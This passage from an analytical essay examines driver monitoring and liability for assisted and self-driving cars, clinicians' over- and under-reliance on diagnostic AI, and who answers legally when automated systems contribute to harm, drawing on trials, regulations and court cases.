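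Even a long look at the road is only indirect evidence of attention. The drafters state that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A camera can show that a driver is looking at the brake lights ahead, but the driver may be thinking about something else.

### A camera in Europe and sleeping drivers in China

In July 2026 the European Union began requiring new cars to have a camera that watches the driver's face. *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) describes the camera as watching for the whole journey, so it also covers people driving without automation. In the same week, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, questioned whether driverless cars should still need manual controls. The two policies are compatible, because a regulator could require cameras in cars that a person has to drive or supervise and still allow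 fully driverless cars to have no steering wheel.

Driver monitoring is supposed to prevent cases like one in eastern China on 1 October 2026, when a motorist filmed a driver who had apparently fallen asleep on a motorway with assistance on. The motorist drove alongside for about three minutes and sounded the horn repeatedly without waking him, according to the state broadcaster's reporters 李 and 曹 (2026), in *太危险，男子高速打开“智驾”后睡着了！*. At 100 km/h, a car covers five kilometres in that time. Regulation 171 does not bind China, but it would have required the car to begin stopping within about 18 seconds if its camera treated closed eyes as looking away. The report doesn't specify what warnings the car gave.

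李 and 曹 also describe two crashes earlier in the year in Hunan province. One driver turned round to get a phone from the back seat, believing the system could handle the car. The other switched assistance on so that he could bend down to pick up a bottle. Both cars drifted into the central barrier, and police held the drivers fully responsible. The first driver was fined 50 yuan, about $7. China's traffic police stress that no car on sale there drives itself, whatever its makers call the system. Drivers can also buy gadgets that supposedly look after the steering wheel for them, which suggests that some are willing to pay to avoid supervising the car.

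### Whether to supervise the driver or end the supervising

With monitoring, the driver and the car supervise each other. The driver checks the car's steering while the car checks the driver's eyes, and the car can warn the driver, stop, or withhold further assistance. This gives the car real but limited authority. Under Regulation 171, the driver can switch the system off at any time and must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of five kilograms. A driver who fails to supervise the system can lose access to assistance, but can still drive manually.

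In 211 Autopilot crashes, an attentive driver would have had time to react, which is a good argument for monitoring. Drivers also reliably respond to warnings. In the IIHS study, they let only 72 of the 3,858 reminders escalate. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating warnings are very effective at changing behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed to turn that change into attention. A camera is harder to fool than a force sensor. An automatic stop protects a driver who has fainted or dozed off.

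But monitoring drivers takes away some of their privacy, and false alarms give them a reason to get around the system. Monitoring also doesn't answer Bainbridge's main objection, that people are poorly suited to watching for rare errors. A camera can keep drivers' eyes on the road, but it doesn't make the job suit them any better, and it doesn't help if the car turns into oncoming traffic with a second's notice. Her argument implies that if failures can happen that fast, the machine should either be able to handle them by itself or not be used.

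There are two ways to remove the driver's supervisory role. One is to automate less, so that the driver steers and the car intervenes only in emergencies. This keeps the driver in practice and has the best crash evidence, but without the comfort that people buy assisted driving for. The other is to make the car driverless. Conditional automation only partly removes this role, because the driver still needs the skill to take over.

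Until carmakers do one or the other, the case for strict monitoring seems strong, because assisted driving gives people a role they perform badly and a camera at least catches the worst lapses. Strict monitoring is harder to justify as a permanent arrangement, since researchers have yet to show that continuous assistance makes driving safer than emergency features alone.

Full automation also has to be justified. In October 2026 NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed through active school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the agency's file covers about 1,000 vehicles and four incidents, none of them a crash, and that a decision on whether to investigate is due around 21 January 2027. A supervising driver who saw the school sign could have braked, but a driverless taxi relies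 on its software to recognise the sign.

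## Keeping clinicians able to disagree

Clinicians, unlike drivers, usually have time to look again and reject a recommendation they distrust. Apart from autonomous systems such as the retinal screening software, nearly every diagnostic tool leaves the final decision to the clinician. This arrangement protects patients only if clinicians reject wrong recommendations and accept correct ones.

They can fail in either direction. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite, ignoring advice that is right. Suppose that a program is right in a share *a* of cases, that the clinician corrects a share *c* of its errors, and that the clinician wrongly overturns a share *s* of its right answers. The clinician's final say improves on the program alone only if

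(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *s*

If the program is right in 90 per cent of cases and the clinician overturns 5 per cent of its right answers, the clinician adds 4.5 errors per 100 cases. The clinician then has to correct 45 per cent of the program's errors just to match the program's accuracy on its own. If the program is right in 98 per cent of cases, overturning right answers at the same rate adds 4.9 errors per 100 cases, which is more than the two that the clinician could remove by correcting all the program's errors.

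### Following wrong advice

The usual starting point is an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks, and Sánchez reports how often they chose the right one.

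| Radiologists | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the advice was wrong. These figures don't show how often wrong advice misleads clinicians in practice. The advice was wrong in 30 per cent of the test cases, far more often than in the systems hospitals use, and no patient depended on the answers. The comparison is also with correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may come from correct advice raising the scores in the middle column.

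A program can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag something. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. Advice that appears to come from a person can mislead clinicians too. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

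Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make errors harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and inserted serious errors into three of the six for the other half.

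Physicians offered unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those offered flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The group offered flawed advice was also less likely to put the right diagnosis first (76.1 per cent against 90.5). Looking at the advice was optional, but about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the averages cover all six cases and only the three with flawed advice lowered the scores, the loss was about 28 points per flawed case. The course did not prevent this loss, but the trial had no untrained group, so untrained physicians might have done worse.

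A clinician may also agree with a wrong recommendation without having been influenced by it, because hard cases mislead both people and machines. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it agreed with it 55.8 per cent of the time, while doctors who couldn't see it reached the same wrong answer 38.8 per cent of the time. Only the 17-point difference could be automation bias, and with so few doctors it was not statistically significant.

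In the same study, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.3 per cent of consultations without the assistant and 74.6 per cent with it. The doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up, which they would normally do. One author has ties to the company that makes the assistant.

Evidence from ordinary practice is less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers tried to distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. They did little better than chance. Physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale, but this test would not detect a physician occasionally accepting a wrong suggestion.

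Doctors tend to be confident that they can disagree with AI. Most of the German trainee general practitioners interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that the decision stayed with them, and one said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it". But three recalled a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by AI.

Feedback alone may not correct the problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI system that classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. All the patients were actually equally sensitive. The physicians saw the result each time they gave the treatment, but they still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

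### Ignoring good advice

The standard example of the opposite failure is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4, a model that newer ones have long overtaken. It gave 50 physicians six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, 16 points more than the physicians who could use it.

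The trial didn't establish why, but Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, clung to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Only the last two are failures to accept good advice, since a physician who wrote a poor prompt may never have received any.

A later trial of treatment decisions had a better result. Physicians with a language model scored significantly higher than those with conventional resources, though still no higher than the model alone (*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*).

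Both failures also occur with real patients. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and an internship. In 2024 they could click a button to get feedback on a case from an early version of a tool called AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of these visits. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of the visits, but in 62 per cent the clinical officers changed nothing in response.

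The reviewers judged 115 of the responses potentially harmful, and 67 of those recommendations ended up wholly or partly in the final notes. The reviewers had safety concerns about the officer's first notes in 547 visits, but the tool removed or reduced a risk in those notes in only 118. The officers seem to have been more likely to follow bad advice than good. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because in 37 cases the harm included leaving out a critical possible diagnosis, and an officer could follow that advice by doing nothing. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

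### When two are worse than one

The largest collection of evidence on this covers medicine and other fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers work, combinations did best when people alone outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating something.

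When the AI was better than people at a task, giving people the final decision tended to make the results worse. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. Clark summarises the finding as "poor performers make poor supervisors". People who are worse at a task than the machine usually also find it harder to recognise its mistakes. Bainbridge had described the same irony in industrial plants.

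A clinician working with AI can do worse than the better of the two would alone and still do better than the clinician would alone. In the treatment trial and the Spanish simulation, physicians did better with AI than without it, so a clinic choosing between aided and unaided doctors would have done well to adopt either tool. Vaccaro and colleagues' result matters when the alternative is to let the program decide alone, which regulators have so far allowed for only a few tasks.

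It also averages results from very different tasks. In the MASAI trial of breast screening, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a clinician can check quickly, such as a spot on an image. Checking a proposed diagnosis for a patient with fever, weight loss and joint pain takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the contrast between the screening studies and the trial by Goh and colleagues.

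### Losing the skill to disagree

Clinicians can overrule a program sensibly only if they can still do the task without it. The main evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected adenomas on the live video.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared only examinations performed without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

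This observational study had no comparison group of centres without the software. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones or for a trend already under way. Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to prompts, rather than lost any skill. A reminder might then restore their performance, which it could not do if they had lost the ability. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

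Sánchez searched the literature in July and August 2026 and found no other study that measured deskilling directly. This study deserves attention, but it is weak evidence that AI makes doctors worse.

The evidence for the software's benefits is firmer. In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent, although the gain in the first trial was mostly in small growths. If these gains and the Polish loss all hold, a clinic would detect adenomas in more patients overall once it used the software in about 30 to 40 per cent of examinations. The patients harmed would be those whose doctor has to work without it, for example during a breakdown or after the doctor moves to a hospital that has not bought it.

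### Judging first, showing doubt and explaining

One remedy is to have clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the advice, so that the advice cannot anchor them. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this order at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

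The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients in response. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and its suggestions about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

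Writing a plan first was therefore not enough to make these health workers good judges of the advice. They all followed the same order, so the study can't show whether they would have chosen even worse if they had seen the advice first. In the PRAIM study, radiologists also judged each mammogram before the safety net appeared, and their second look did lead to cancer diagnoses. The radiologists were specialists checking a marked spot on an image, whereas the health workers had much less training than the physicians and often lacked the information to judge a suggestion. The model lacked this information too, and its feedback improved only slightly when the researchers gave it the symptoms that the physicians had recorded.

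Another remedy is to show clinicians how doubtful the advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, had nearly the same design as the one in Pakistan, with 72 physicians trained in AI, six cases and deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light. The ratings came from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

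This is the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers randomly assigned the cue itself. But the trial may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers planted the errors in one model's output and there was no particular reason for the other three to share them. A case that misleads one model may mislead all four, and the light would then be green. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

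Explanations are the most popular remedy, and the US exemption for decision-support software partly depends on them, but the evidence for them is weaker. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. An explanation helps if it gives the clinician something to check, such as a laboratory value or a passage in a guideline, but one that only makes the conclusion sound better also makes wrong advice more persuasive.

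### AI Consult and the red alert

A program can also stay silent unless it disagrees with the clinician. Penda rebuilt AI Consult in this way in January 2025, after finding that officers used the button in only about 60 per cent of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the new version works:

1. The clinical officer fills in part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on to the next field.
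2. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, along with Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad practice.
3. Within about three seconds, the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to read and acknowledge before continuing.
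5. The officer changes the entry or leaves it as it is. If the officer changes it, the software checks again.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. At first, it ran when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The threshold for a red alert mattered just as much. Early versions flagged every gap in a patient's history and produced too many alerts, so Penda made the check more lenient to keep officers from starting to ignore the alerts.

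Penda gave the tool to a random half of its officers. For the other half, it ran invisibly so the researchers could count the alerts those officers would have seen. In the first weeks the alerts made almost no difference, and both groups finished 35 to 40 per cent of visits with a red alert unresolved. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20 per cent among officers with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among those without it.

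Independent physicians who read a sample of the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. Pairs of these physicians agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. The share of patients who said they felt better eight days later did not differ significantly between the groups.

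The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among officers with the tool, and did not fall among the others. The officers with the tool seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them, the reverse of what the Polish study suggests. But nobody tested them with the tool switched off, and some may only have learned to write notes that passed its checks.

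*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that measured outcomes for 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit and leaves a small one possible. With the tool, reviewers again rated the notes as better, and patients' antibiotics cost about 15 US cents less per visit, a saving greater than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

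The average can hide cases that matter a great deal. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a child who "would have just gone home" without the tool. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged 918 safe and appropriate, 42 unsafe or inappropriate, and the rest neutral. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 716 cases. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to act on the alerts. A pop-up can make clinicians look at a disagreement, but many at Penda needed coaching before they acted on it.

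### Better support, or less say

These results support two different conclusions. On one reading, clinicians make poor use of their final say because designers and managers give them too little help. Coaching at Penda halved the share of unresolved red alerts without reducing the officers' authority, and a traffic-light display helped physicians resist planted errors. Clinicians also know things that are not in a program's record, such as how ill a child looks. In most of the experiments in which AI alone did best, someone had already written down all the relevant facts for it, whereas finding those facts is much of the work in a consultation.

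On the other reading, giving clinicians the final say itself sometimes harms patients. GPT-4 alone far outscored the physicians who could consult it. The doctors who edited AMIE's drafts made its diagnoses worse more often than better. If the panel was right about the red alerts at Penda, requiring officers to obey every one would have put 42 bad recommendations into effect, far fewer than the 716 unjustified responses the officers chose.

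The second reading is convincing for tasks in which researchers have tested the program alone on real patients and its input does not depend on the clinician's judgement. Retinal photographs meet both conditions, and low-risk mammograms may eventually meet them too. The second reading is much less convincing for consultations. The panel at Penda judged the alerts from written records. In Nigeria, physicians who read only the notes also preferred the AI-assisted plans, while physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. The Penda panel may likewise have overrated the alerts, and some of those 716 responses may have been sensible.

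Clinics could also send unresolved red alerts to a second clinician, so that neither the AI nor the first clinician makes the final decision. ScreenTrustCAD did something similar when it sent doubtful mammograms to a meeting of radiologists. At Penda, however, at least one visit in five would have needed this review, and many such clinics have no one to give a second opinion.

To find out whether patients do better when clinicians are free to refuse, researchers would have to compare patient outcomes under that freedom and under a stricter rule. Deaths and hospital admissions are so rare in primary care that, by the estimate Agweyu and colleagues cite, detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they enrolled.

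## Deciding who answers for harm after control has passed

In both fields, responsibility depends on more than who was in control. A clinician who is free to reject an algorithm's advice may have to defend doing so in court if the patient is harmed. A driver who takes the wheel too late may be prosecuted. People can be liable for what a machine did, and a carmaker can be liable for a crash even if the driver was pressing the accelerator at the time.

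### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can end up taking the blame for failures over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, though a car's crumple zone protects the people inside rather than the technology.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the pilots suddenly had to fly without the usual automatic protections. They responded wrongly to a stall, and all 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft whose crews mainly monitor the automation.

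Elish also notes that, under regulators' certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the malfunction is officially attributed to the human. Someone could say the same of a car that issues its takeover request on time.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, because the machine displayed an error and indicated that it had delivered no dose. The public also learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which an operator was visibly present. The theory concerns public perceptions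 of blame, which may influence courts but differ from legal liability.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
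| About 6 s | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 s | The system determines that a collision is imminent and relies on Vasquez to act |
| About 1 s | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez begins to steer, at 39 mph |

Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it. By the time the system recognised the danger, Vasquez had less than half the average takeover time in simulator studies. But her job was to watch the road throughout, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

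The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a failure to guard against their complacency. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether operators were paying attention. Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax supervision of testing were also factors.

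Prosecutors divided the blame much less evenly. WAMC (2019) reported that in March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The company had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). Vasquez was the only person charged. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor's argument that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. They also disputed that she had been watching television, and said she was reading work messages on a second phone.

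The case fits Elish's description only partly. Vasquez had more control than the people Elish describes, since she could have braked at any point without waiting for a request, and her conduct was a cause of the death. But Uber gave one person a task that Bainbridge had shown people do badly, removed two safeguards and seldom checked on her. I think the absence of any criminal case against the people who made those decisions is stronger evidence of a crumple zone than her conviction is.

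### Three legal answers for drivers

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that only assist the driver, so according to UNECE "there is no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". However, the regulation sets conditions for approving cars and is not intended to impose requirements on drivers. National courts decide whether a driver committed an offence or has to pay damages, and they can find the manufacturer at fault too.

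The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes almost the opposite approach for cars that regulators have authorised as self-driving. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A company called the authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for the car's behaviour to the regulator, which can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The company and its responsible managers can also be prosecuted for giving false safety information or withholding it. This liability would have filled part of the gap in the Uber case.

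Despite the immunity, the user-in-charge must be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. When the car issues a transition demand, the immunity lasts until the user takes control or the transition period runs out. The user is then legally exposed, but the car must still be able to deal safely with a user who never responds.

The immunity does not yet protect anyone. The government aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, though it decided to allow pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. In May 2026, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* still described the older arrangement under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Ministers list cars that can safely drive themselves without anyone monitoring them, and the insurer pays if a listed car causes an accident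 while driving itself. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims, including the person in the driver's seat, do not first have to prove that the software or its maker was at fault.

Under 2017 amendments to Germany's Road Traffic Act, a person who switches on highly automated driving remains the legal driver (*Fahrzeugführer*) even while the car steers. The driver may turn their attention away from the traffic but must stay ready to perceive what is happening. They must take over without undue delay if the car requests it, or if obvious circumstances show that it can no longer drive itself safely. A driver who hears a tyre burst or sees that the road has flooded therefore cannot wait for a request.

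Victims in Germany can also claim from the car's registered keeper, who is liable even if not at fault, and in practice from the keeper's insurer. The driver is liable too, unless they can show that they were not at fault. German law protects victims well but leaves drivers uncertain about how far they can disengage. They may watch a film, for example, but possibly not with noise-cancelling headphones. British law is clearer for the user, but their legal position changes sharply when a countdown ends.

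### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In the United States, juries often divide responsibility after the event. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through a junction at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

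In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. Insurance Journal (2026) describes the verdict as the first by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla had won two earlier Autopilot trials in California, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

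The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented Autopilot from running on roads it was not designed for and should have checked drivers' attention more effectively. Tesla had described where the system was meant to work but had not restricted it to those roads. The lawyers also criticised the name "Autopilot". Regulation 171 similarly warns that misleading marketing can make drivers rely too much on a system.

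Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver rather than a bystander, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In most states, a driver who was 67 per cent to blame would have recovered nothing for their own injuries. The same failure could therefore cost Tesla $243 million or nothing, depending on whether it harmed a bystander or the driver.

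Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla in a July filing, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which argues that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The brief adds that automatic braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars brake more often for hazards that were not there, and that penalising a company for leaving out further safety features will discourage it from offering the first one.

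The point about false alarms is serious. Geofencing and driver-facing cameras were indeed not industry custom in 2019, but that argument is less persuasive because General Motors had sold a system with both since 2017. It is harder to say whether these features would have stopped McGee, since a driver with a foot on the accelerator may keep going after the assistance switches off.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment. If it upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending when the states filed their briefs, so the size of the award is less secure than the finding that a distracted driver does not automatically absolve the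 carmaker.

### A late takeover under each rule

Suppose a car with conditional automation is approaching roadworks on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat plays a game on a phone. The car issues a takeover request, giving the person ten seconds to take control. In one version, the car clips a road worker after six seconds, before the person has reacted. In the other, the person grabs the wheel after twelve seconds, as the car is slowing down, and swerves into a motorcyclist.

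| Rule | Car hits the worker at 6 s | Person hits the motorcyclist at 12 s |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, if the car had only assisted driving | The driver remains responsible | The driver remains responsible |
| UK Act of 2024, once in force | The user is immune from prosecution for how the car drove, and the company answers to the regulator | The immunity has ended, and the person answers for the swerve |
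| German law | The keeper is liable. The driver is too, unless they show that they were not at fault | The keeper is liable, and the driver probably cannot escape fault |
| Florida law | A jury divides fault, and the carmaker pays its share if the car was defective | The same, with a larger share likely for the driver |

The German driver's legal position at six seconds depends on what "undue delay" means. A court might accept that a person needs six seconds to understand the scene, especially since drivers normally get at least ten under UN Regulation 157 before the car begins to stop. It might be less lenient if cones and flashing lights had been visible for half a minute.

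At 12 seconds, the person has control under every rule, but the crash may have an earlier cause. If the car's sensors should have detected the roadworks sooner, the manufacturer made the takeover more hurried than necessary. The UK Act does not prevent an insurer from pursuing the manufacturer for this. A criminal court would still have to decide whether the person, who had been allowed to play a game a few seconds earlier, drove badly enough to commit an offence.

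### Why the clinician usually remains liable

A patient who sues over a wrong diagnosis usually has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and that this caused the harm. Courts have decided few cases about diagnostic AI, but existing law generally treats such software as a tool the clinician uses. The clinician owes the patient a duty of care and makes the final decision. The hospital often has to pay as the clinician's employer.

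China also bases malpractice liability on fault, according to Zhang's *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (2026). Doctors there have a separate duty to inform patients. In a 1999 case, a court held a hospital liable for failing to disclose the risk of a drooping eyelid, although the operation had been appropriate. A hospital might similarly use an algorithm well and still be liable for what it failed to tell the patient. Zhang proposes four levels of medical AI, with the duty to inform and the division of liability depending on how much the system decides by itself.

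In 2019 the American legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen described how an algorithm's advice might affect a doctor's legal liability. A doctor who gives standard care is generally safe from liability, even if an algorithm correctly recommended something else. A doctor who follows an algorithm away from standard care risks liability if the patient is harmed. Doctors are therefore safest using the software only to confirm what they would have done anyway, so any advice that is better than current practice goes unused.

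Ordinary people may judge doctors differently. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI system gave treatment advice. The system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice did not improve their judgments in the same way. Participants seem to have considered both whether the care was standard and whether the doctor followed the advice.

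In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 participants to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed a diagnosis. When the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, about 73 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 50 per cent when the AI missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were about 79 and 64 per cent. Participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

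These people read short summaries and did not deliberate with other jurors or hear rival experts, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. But they suggest that any alert a radiologist rejects may be used as evidence. A radiologist who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to accept more alerts from a safety net like PRAIM's, even if that means recalling more healthy women. If the law is to leave clinicians free to disagree with the software, courts need to hear how often it is wrong as well as what it reported about the patient in the case.

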